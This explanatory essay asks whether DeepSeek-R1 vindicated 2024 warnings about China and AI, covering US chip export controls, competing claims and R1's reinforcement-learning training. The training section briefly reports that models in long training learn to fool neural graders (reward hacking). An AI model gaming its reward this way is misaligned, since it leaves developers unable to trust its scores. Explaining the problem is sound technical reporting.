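# Whether the DeepSeek-R1 release of January 2025 vindicated the 2024 warnings about China and AI

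## DeepSeek, reasoning models and US chip export controls

DeepSeek-R1 is an AI language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it for free, and it roughly matched o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on mathematics and coding tests. A week later Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, a record. People who had spent 2024 warning about Chinese AI said that events had proved them right, and so did some of their opponents.

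Both camps could say so because "the warnings about China" covered several separate claims:

- The narrow-lead claim: China was, or soon could be, close behind the United States in AI.
- The theft claim: China would catch up by taking American algorithms or models.
- The chip-denial claim: keeping advanced chips from China can preserve an American lead.
- The state-effort claim: the Chinese government was mounting, or would mount, a national drive to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people do.

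A number of writers concluded from some mix of these warnings that US policy should prioritize reaching powerful AI first over other aims (the "race conclusion").

R1 is much stronger evidence on some of these claims than on others. Outsiders could run the model and score it, so its release gave fairly direct evidence of how far behind China was. They could not see what DeepSeek had trained it on, so the theft claim rests on indirect signs. Testing the chip-denial claim means estimating what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, or with fewer. A hedge fund paid for R1, so the model's quality is weak evidence of the Chinese government's intentions. The race conclusion depends partly on how one weighs the dangers of hurrying, and test scores don't measure that.

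Here, R1 vindicates a claim if the claim, as originally worded, made such a release more likely than rival claims did. If a supporter and a critic of chip restrictions would both have given even odds on a strong Chinese model by early 2025, its arrival gives neither a reason to switch sides. Retrofitting means presenting an event as proof of a view that had not predicted it and would have survived the opposite outcome. R1 could easily be used this way. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary published about two weeks after the release, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim describe critics who took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that the restrictions had backfired and should be lifted. Lin and Heim concluded from the same models that Washington should close the gaps in the restrictions.

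### Language models and training compute

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It produces whole answers by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. It calculates these predictions using billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. In the stage of training called pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, compare each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to make that word more probable.

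Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers often measure it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, the model on which it built R1. That is equivalent to 2,000 chips running continuously for a little over eight weeks.

Other things equal, more training compute produces a better model, and the improvement is smooth enough to plan around. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, was among the first to document this pattern. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates it with invented figures: a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling because researchers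 find better methods. RAND estimates that the compute needed has halved roughly every eight months over the past twelve years.

The final training run is also only one use of a company's chips. Researchers need them for earlier experiments, many of which fail. Once a model is public, answering users (inference) takes computation too. A company can therefore train a good model and still be short of chips.

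Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. The capability gap is the time between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it.

### What a reasoning model does differently

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts answering straight away. On a hard equation, a reasoning model may try one method, check the result, find an error and try another, sometimes writing thousands of words before it gives the answer.

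Developers get this behaviour by adding a second training stage, reinforcement learning, after pretraining. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the computer scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes a procedure of this kind, starting from V3.

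Reasoning models shift some of the demand for chips from training to use, since a longer chain of thought takes more computation per answer. When DeepSeek (2024) announced an early version of R1, it reported that the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose steadily as its chains of thought grew longer. DeepSeek let users read those chains in full, but OpenAI did not show o1's in full. Amodei suspects that this difference in the interface was one of the main reasons for the public excitement about R1.

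### Open weights

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, as OpenAI did with o1, or it can publish the weights. If the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, a very permissive software licence that allows commercial use.

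The company's announcement also invited people to "distill" the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives the new model much of the older one's ability for a fraction of the effort. DeepSeek itself published six smaller models distilled from R1.

Because DeepSeek released its model's weights, outsiders can easily test the model. Amodei points out that they can also verify its size, but not how much text it was trained on. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company can look up where the text came from.

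### The company

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which uses AI to predict market movements (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*). Liang co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2019 it ranked as the top Chinese hedge fund, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

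High-Flyer was in high-frequency trading, where profits depend on making calculations fractions of a second faster. Such firms run their own data centres and employ engineers who are very good at getting speed out of hardware. High-Flyer also bought an unusual number of chips for a fund. It had about 1,000 in 2019 and, according to a CSIS report citing the *Financial Times*, more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 by mid-2022. The A100 was then the most advanced AI chip in the world, and only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many. So when Liang set up DeepSeek with AGI as its declared aim, he already had the computers, and he had bought the A100s before the United States restricted them.

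Few people in the West outside the AI field had heard of DeepSeek before the winter of 2024–25. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the American bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been.

### The export controls up to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the restrictions by saying that China was using such chips for weapons development, military planning and the surveillance of its own citizens. The rules formally require sellers to get a licence, but for the best chips they have worked as a ban.

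The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Interconnect speed matters because training spreads the work over thousands of chips. The A100 exceeded both limits, as did its successor, the H100, the best-known chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia responded with the A800 and, in the Hopper generation, the H800, versions for China that had slower interconnects but much the same processing power. According to CSIS, officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017 and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could slow down a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses on it. The H800 needed only a little redesign.

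Chinese companies could therefore buy H800s lawfully for about a year. The second round of controls, announced on 17 October 2023, ended that. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and several other products. The government had allowed thirty days before the rule took effect, but brought it into force within a week, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

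Nvidia then sold China a third Hopper chip, the H20, which stayed under the new limits. RAND rates its computing performance as 6.7 times worse than the H100's, a serious disadvantage in training. But its memory is fast, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

| Round | What it restricted | H100 | H800 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Top AI chips; chipmaking equipment | Barred | Allowed | Not yet on sale |
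| October 2023 | Chips built to fit under the 2022 limits | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| January 2025 | Routes through other countries and through foreign chip factories | Barred | Barred | Allowed |

The December 2024 round of US export controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei needed to import it. News of the plan had leaked months earlier, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

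In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added two more rules. The AI diffusion framework of 13 January extended controls to much of the rest of the world, partly to stop smuggling and partly to stop Chinese companies from building data centres abroad. The "Foundry Rule" of 15 January covered factories that make chips to other firms' designs, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which had made large numbers of AI chips for Huawei that were ordered through shell companies. Neither rule restricted the H20, which China could keep buying until 9 April 2025, when, according to Nvidia (2025), the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip there.

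Only the first two rounds of export controls could have made much difference to R1. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, and Amodei dates that training to November and December 2024, when the memory controls were brand new and the January rules did not yet exist.

### Timeline

- September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1.
- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online and reported that it performed at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics tests.
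- Late December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model without the reasoning stage.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration.
- 27 January 2025: Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent.
- 29 January 2025: Amodei published his essay, which argued that DeepSeek's models made export controls more important than before.
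- 29 January 2025: OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models, as CSIS recount.

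## What was said about China in 2024 and what would have borne it out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon after. The chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", contains some version of all four claims and of the race conclusion. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, noted at the time that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

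Several other texts followed:

- 25 July 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Who will control the future of AI?* in the *Washington Post*.
- October 2024: Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay mostly about the good that AI could do, with a passage on how democracies should deal with their rivals.
- 19 November 2024: Congress received the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress had set up the commission in 2000 to watch the security side of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report.
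- 6 January 2025: the *Wall Street Journal* carried an article by Amodei and Pottinger (2025), *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

The January article is not strictly a 2024 warning. It appeared after DeepSeek had released V3 and previewed R1, so Amodei and Pottinger could have known how good Chinese models had become. They did not mention DeepSeek by name.

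### How far behind people thought China was

In spring 2024 most American commentators thought the United States was comfortably ahead. Chandler and Gordon (2024), in *The one key difference between the U.S. and China*, called it the clear front-runner since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They recalled that the conventional wisdom in 2018 had favored China, because it had more people to supply data and its industry had massive government support. By May 2024 China had about 260 generative AI start-ups, but they trailed American ones in technology and fundraising. Chandler and Gordon named four valued at more than a billion dollars (Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and 01.ai) and did not include DeepSeek.

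Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google and later chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, told Nathan Gardels in spring 2024 that China was about two years behind. In that interview, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he said he had looked at the Chinese scene "at some length" and thought the chip restrictions had held back the big companies there. In May he told a conference in Washington that the American lead was "two or three years, probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*.

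Schmidt's estimate is useful because anyone can check it against release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a two-year gap would have put the Chinese equivalent in about September 2026. R1 came out in January 2025, about twenty months earlier.

A year earlier, three researchers on Chinese AI had made the best-known case that Americans were overrating China (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* was a response to the argument, which Altman had raised at a Senate hearing in May 2023, that regulating American AI companies would hand the lead to China. They argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and still depended heavily on American research, and that Chinese developers already worked under much tighter rules. Even if regulation did slow American companies, which they doubted, China did not appear "poised to surge ahead".

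How much R1 counts against them depends on whether that phrase is read as a description of June 2023 or as a forecast for the next two years. The description was sound, and Aschenbrenner agreed with most of it a year later, but the forecast looks poor. R1 came out nineteen months after their article, and probably few readers came away from the article expecting a Chinese model to roughly match OpenAI's best public one by then.

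Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs". His example was Yi-Large, a Chinese model that reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a public leaderboard more than a year after GPT-4 came out. An earlier model from the same family, Yi-34B, had essentially the architecture of Meta's free Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. Chinese researchers published more AI papers than Americans, but in his view they had not produced any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. He expected Western labs to stay "well ahead" by default, because they had most of the talent. He guessed that their better methods might soon be equivalent to a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power.

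Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could become competitive in AI once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He wrote that the way to do it would be to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He compared writing off China in 2024 to writing off Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and Google had not yet fully committed to competing. A year and a half later, Google was a serious rival.

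His version of the narrow-lead claim was conditional. He expected China to close the gap if the Party mobilised, built enormous data centres, and used spies to get the methods out of American labs. R1 arrived seven and a half months after he published. Unless some of those conditions had been met by then, a Chinese model roughly level with o1 should have surprised him too. The chapter's tone, more than its content, explains why some people remember it as a prediction of something like R1.

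Altman's wording was much looser. He wrote that the United States had a lead, "but continued leadership is far from guaranteed". This is compatible with a Chinese model matching o1 in January 2025 and with China falling further behind for ten years.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the United States then led the world in AI models, and thought it was also ahead in advanced chips and total computing power. The commission's description of the two countries as "neck-and-neck" is easy to misquote because it covered emerging technologies as a group, including quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. The commission came closest to anticipating R1 when it remarked that China had shown "some ability to innovate around" the export controls. Its text was current to 11 October 2024, before DeepSeek had shown any reasoning model.

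Schmidt made the plainest narrow-lead claim before R1, after changing his mind. On 18 November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He argued that China had the engineers, the data, more electric power for training and government subsidies for the industry, and that Chinese companies "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online two days later.

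Schmidt deserves some credit for issuing his warning before R1's release partly bore it out. But he overstated China's position by describing a Chinese lead, when R1 only roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. His spring estimate of the American lead was too high and his November estimate was probably too low, so quoting only one of them misrepresents his accuracy.

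### Theft, leaks and copying

The most specific claim in Aschenbrenner's chapter was about theft. He reasoned that better algorithms account for at least half of the progress in AI, with more computing power accounting for the rest, and that American labs were then working out the algorithms for AGI. He thought their security was so weak that China could easily infiltrate them. In a summary of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the labs were handing the secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". Unless they locked down "very soon", he expected the key ingredients to leak within 12 to 24 months, which would let China match American capabilities. He also described a worse case, in which Chinese spies would steal the weights of a finished AGI, so China would not have to train one.

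One objection to this is that stolen methods aren't much use without people who have the skill to apply them. Aschenbrenner agreed in a footnote that training a very large model takes hands-on skill that nobody can write down, but he said Chinese teams had shown that they already had it. In his view, they lacked technical details such as the model's architecture and the right scaling laws, which an insider could pass on "in a one-hour call".

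This is a decent answer, but it weakens the rest of his argument. If Chinese engineers were that good, they might also find the recipes themselves, or different ones that worked as well. He gave little reason to rule this out beyond their record up to mid-2024. A strong Chinese model built on its developer's own ideas would therefore count against the theft claim but support the warning that China could catch up.

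Altman also worried about theft. The first of his four proposals was better cyberdefence, to stop hackers from stealing "model weights and AI training data".

Both men described break-ins. Neither mentioned distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of after R1 and which needs only the answers that any customer can get. If either man had listed distillation among the dangers, proof of it would have clearly confirmed his warning. As it is, proof would show that a Chinese company had gained from American work without permission, which fits the general warning, but by a method that neither man described. Locking down the labs would not have prevented distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see what the model writes.

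Chinese developers also copied a good deal without stealing it. Yi-34B was based partly on a model that Meta had released for free. Schmidt told Gardels that essentially all the work he had seen on his most recent trip to China started from Western open models, which Chinese developers had then improved. That worried him more than chips did. At Harvard he said that software "is almost impossible to bottle". If Chinese developers caught up by reading American papers and building on American open models, the theft claim as Aschenbrenner worded it would be wrong, and tighter security at the leading labs would have made little difference.

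### What keeping chips from China was supposed to do

People made both a strong and a weak version of the claim that denying China advanced chips would hold back its AI. The strong version was that a country without the best chips would stay years behind, while the weak version was only that it would pay more and reach the same capabilities later.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips". The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it. "Blocking" suggests the strong version of the claim and "delaying" the weak one, so the passage doesn't show which one Amodei held.

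Amodei and Pottinger were firmer in their January article, writing that the controls "appear to have been effective". They cited the unnamed chief executive of a leading Chinese AI company, who had recently called the chip embargo his main obstacle. They also cited the head of the Dutch company ASML, the world's largest maker of chipmaking machines, who had predicted that the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in manufacturing high-end chips. They concluded that China would probably need "years if not decades" to catch up in the quality and quantity of its chips.

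That forecast is about chips, not AI models. A country can be ten years behind in making chips but only a few months behind in AI if its companies have bought, smuggled or rented enough foreign chips. Amodei and Pottinger warned that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips, and that this was helping China to catch up. So even their fairly strong claim was compatible with a good Chinese model, provided that its developer had got the chips through a gap in the rules.

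Their unnamed executive sounds a lot like DeepSeek's Liang, who had complained about the chip bans in almost the same terms in July 2024. If they did mean him, their main evidence that the controls were succeeding came from the head of the company that released R1 two weeks later. That would be embarrassing, but it would not refute them, because a company can be short of chips and still match o1. Liang's complaint was about what DeepSeek could have built with more chips.

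Schmidt stated the weak version most clearly. He told Gardels that slower chips can also train the largest models and that "you just need more of them". He called the restrictions "a cost tax" on Chinese development, which would make it harder and slower but not prevent it. By November he was less sure that they did even that, and told the Harvard audience that constraining hardware had "worked for a while".

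Aschenbrenner called the export controls "incredibly prescient", but in the same chapter he mocked the idea that they had neutered China and argued that China could make good enough chips at home. "7nm is enough!" he wrote. The term 7nm refers to a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Chinese factories seemed to have reached 7nm, and they would struggle to go further without a type of machine they could not buy. But Nvidia had made its A100 chip on a 7nm process, and developers had trained very capable models on A100s.

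He backed this up with a rough price comparison. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese 7nm chip, performed about as well as an A100 and cost around $17,000. Nvidia's H100 was perhaps three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000, or about $7,000 to $8,000 for the computing power of one A100. The same computing power therefore cost a bit more than twice as much on Ascends.

Tripling the cost of manufacturing chips would raise the cost of a data centre by less than a quarter, on Aschenbrenner's figures. He estimated that manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than a fifth of what Nvidia charged for a chip, and that chips made up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre.

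He acknowledged that observers disagreed about how many of the chips from Chinese production lines worked, and that outsiders could not tell how many China would be able to make. Chinese chips still relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, and he was puzzled that the United States had not restricted it. The United States did so six months later, in its December 2024 round of export controls.

R1 is a weak test of this argument. Aschenbrenner was writing about Chinese-made chips in data centres costing $100 billion or more, several years in the future, whereas DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800s in a modest-sized run. R1 also doesn't test his idea that China would outbuild the United States, because it did not need anything on the scale he had in mind. He thought electricity would be the real limit on the largest future data centres, and that China had an edge because it had added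 about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

### Whether Beijing was already trying

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner did not believe that China had a national AGI programme. He wrote "if and when" the Party wakes up, and he thought it would be woken by AI starting to automate the work of software engineers, exploding revenues and companies worth ten trillion dollars. He considered that he might be wrong if the government proved incompetent or smothered the industry with rules for fear of losing control, but he would not count on either. His advice was to "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. One can accept this as prudent planning without thinking that the effort exists.

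Altman wrote as though the spending was coming. He said authoritarian governments were "willing to spend enormous amounts of money to catch up and ultimately overtake us", and he cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. China does have that aim, but it covers many kinds of AI, including face recognition and factory robots, and a government can want to lead in all of them without making any special attempt at AGI.

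The commission found that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. A strong model from a state laboratory would confirm this finding, and a reader could also count one from a private company by deciding that the company was only ostensibly private. R1 adds very little support to a claim worded this way, because hardly any Chinese model could have counted against it.

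The commission's evidence also did not fully support its main recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The findings on AI in its summary describe China using the technology for economic growth and for military purposes such as drones, data processing and decision-making, but do not mention a Chinese attempt to build AGI.

Some statements from 2024 gave reasons to doubt that China was making a national drive for AGI. Schmidt told Gardels in the spring that investment in China was "not at the same level" as in the United States, for reasons he did not fully understand. He expected the Party to restrict generative AI heavily, because a chatbot that will discuss anything threatens its control of information. Chandler and Gordon also observed that Chinese AI firms had to work within a strict regulatory framework while the US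 Senate was putting off AI safety laws. In November Schmidt gave more weight to subsidies, though subsidies do not by themselves amount to a national drive for AGI.

Supporting the state-effort claim would have required evidence that the state was behind R1, such as government money, government computers or orders from Beijing, because the model's quality doesn't show who backed it.

### The case for racing and the case against it

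Aschenbrenner concluded that "the United States must win". He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to disable another country's nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might be sufficient. A dictator with that power could make his rule permanent. A treaty to hold everyone back would not last, because each side could gain so much by breaking it and would fear that the other was about to. He therefore thought the only option was for the democracies to get well ahead and stay there.

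He wanted the lead partly for safety, which people who quote him tend to leave out. He argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, but that with a two-month lead it could not stop at all. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would share the peaceful benefits and accept limits on the technology.

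If R1 showed that China was only a few months behind, the United States lacked the lead that Aschenbrenner's plan requires. That could be a reason to move faster and regain it, or a sign that no policy will produce a two-year lead. In the second case, racing would lead to the close contest that he thought most dangerous.

The other advocates reached similar conclusions with less argument. Amodei wanted the democracies to secure their lead by "scaling quickly", among other means, and then offer the rest of the world a share of the benefits in return for support. Amodei and Pottinger thought the next four years would matter most because gains in AI would build on one another. Schmidt told his Harvard audience that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified". One of the commissioners told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift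 the global balance (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*).

Altman was an ambiguous case. He wrote that there was "no third option" between a democratic future for AI and an authoritarian one, and he told an interviewer that the democratic world needed "to win here" (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). But he also called for ongoing dialogue with China about safety, and he had an obvious commercial interest in parts of his programme, above all the data centres and power plants he wanted government to help build.

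Tegmark thought that the whole strategy was a mistake, and published his reply to Amodei in October 2024. In an arms race, he argued, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He called this one a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either reaches the finish. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
2. If the United States races, China will almost certainly race too.
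3. Two countries in a race will both cut corners on safety.
4. So somebody will probably build an AGI that nobody can control, and it will not matter much whose it was.

Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of advanced AI systems but expect to avoid it. Being first to build these systems is worth a great deal if they are right, but nothing if Tegmark is right that people would lose control.

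Tegmark's alternative was to develop tool AI at full speed, his term for controllable systems that do particular jobs, and to hold back AGI until its makers could give quantitative safety guarantees like those regulators demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He answered Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties by arguing that the plan could start without one. Every country already sets safety standards for medicines and aircraft for its own protection, and the United States and China could each do the same for AI and coordinate later. This works only if both governments come to believe that AGI is as dangerous to its owner as he thinks, and in 2024 there was little sign of that in Washington.

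### How to tell whether R1 supported a claim

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over another. It is the probability of the evidence if claim A is true, divided by its probability if claim B is true. To update, multiply the odds you gave A against B beforehand by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a Chinese model at the level of o1 by January 2025 had a probability of 0.5 if the narrow-lead claim was true and 0.05 if China was years behind. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody wrote such probabilities down in advance. R1 then multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow-lead claim by ten. Someone who had thought the "years behind" view four times as likely as the narrow-lead claim should now favour the narrow-lead claim by 2.5 to 1. If these are the only two options, the probability that person assigns to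 the narrow-lead claim rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

If January 2025 had passed without such a model, the ratio on the same numbers would have been 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and the odds on a narrow lead would have roughly halved. A commentator who claims the tenfold gain should have been prepared to accept that reduction. A practical test for retrofitting is to consider how the commentator would have responded to a January without such a model. If they would have dismissed it by saying that the Chinese were biding their time, then R1 was not really evidence for what they believed.

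How strongly R1 supports the narrow-lead claim also depends on which rival claim it is compared with. On Schmidt's November view that China was already pulling ahead, the probability of a model like R1 might have been 0.6. The likelihood ratio between the two claims is then about 0.8, so R1 does very little to distinguish them.

The likelihood ratio for the conclusion that racing is wise is close to 1. If a model like R1 had a probability of 0.3 whether racing is wise or foolish, the ratio would be exactly 1 and R1's release would not change the odds. It is hard to see why the two probabilities would differ, because whether racing is wise depends mainly on whether anyone can control AGI and on what governments would do with it, and DeepSeek's mathematics scores don't depend on either. R1 can affect the conclusion only through its premises, for example by making a two-year American lead look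 harder to keep.

Anyone who felt vindicated on every count has a further problem, because the narrow-lead claim and the strong chip-denial claim are hard to reconcile. The United States had restricted advanced chips since October 2022. If those restrictions were enough to keep China years behind, a Chinese model level with o1 in January 2025 was very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 0.05 again. The release that multiplies the odds of a narrow lead by ten is then equally strong evidence against the strong chip-denial claim.

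One defense is that the controls needed more time, since DeepSeek had bought A100s before they began and H800s while those were still legal. This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim, made two weeks before R1, that the controls already appeared to be effective. The other defense is to fall back on the weak version, that chip controls slow China down compared with what it would otherwise have done. The weak version is compatible with a narrow lead, but R1 gives it little support, because R1 could have appeared whether the controls had delayed DeepSeek by a year or not at all.

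| Claim | What would have counted for it | What would have counted against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow lead | A Chinese model matching a leading American one within months | Chinese models still trailing by two years or more |
| Theft | Proof that DeepSeek used stolen algorithms or weights; proof of distillation would count in part | A strong model built on DeepSeek's own methods or on published work |
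| Chip denial, strong version | No Chinese model near the frontier while the controls last | A model near the frontier, trained on chips that the controls allowed |
| Chip denial, weak version | Signs that DeepSeek paid more, waited longer or dropped projects for lack of chips | Signs that more or better chips would have made no difference |
| State effort | Government money, computers or orders behind the model | A private company building it for its own reasons, with no special state help |
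| Race conclusion | Evidence that a large lead is attainable and that the winner could control AGI | Evidence that no lead lasts, or that nobody could control what they built |

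## How R1 was built and how close it came to American models

V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network is split into blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a great deal while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

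### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

Developers usually show a model many worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first tried skipping this step. It gave the V3 base model questions, told it to write out its reasoning before its answer, and left everything else to reinforcement learning. It called the resulting model R1-Zero. The researchers suspected that human solutions might limit a model, because people tend to leave out steps such as checking their work, and because a model that imitates people has little chance to find a better method.

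DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a computer checked by comparing the final number with the known one or by running the model's program against test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because a model in long training tends to find answers that fool such a grader, a problem called reward hacking.

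DeepSeek's training set included 26,000 mathematics questions, but no proofs, because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

### Group relative policy optimization

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
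2. The computer gives each answer a reward. In the simplest case this is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

The formula for the advantage is:

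advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

If only 1 of the 16 is right, that answer scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success on a hard question much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the starting model already solves hard problems some of the time, which is one reason V3's quality mattered so much.

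To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much any one update can change the probability of an answer. It also applies a small penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and a total of 512 answers.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was probably that it saved computation and effort.

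R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, and reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. The model's answers also became much longer. As it increasingly rechecked its work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek attributes this kind of checking partly to V3's pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. The base model could therefore already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning picked out the ones that worked.

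### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Starter examples. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The base model then learned from these examples.
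2. Reinforcement learning. This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The extra reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but easier to read.
3. Filtered fine-tuning data. The model from the second stage wrote many answers, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
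4. A second round of reinforcement learning. This mixed reasoning questions with general requests, for which neural networks trained on preferences did the grading. DeepSeek used those graders only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

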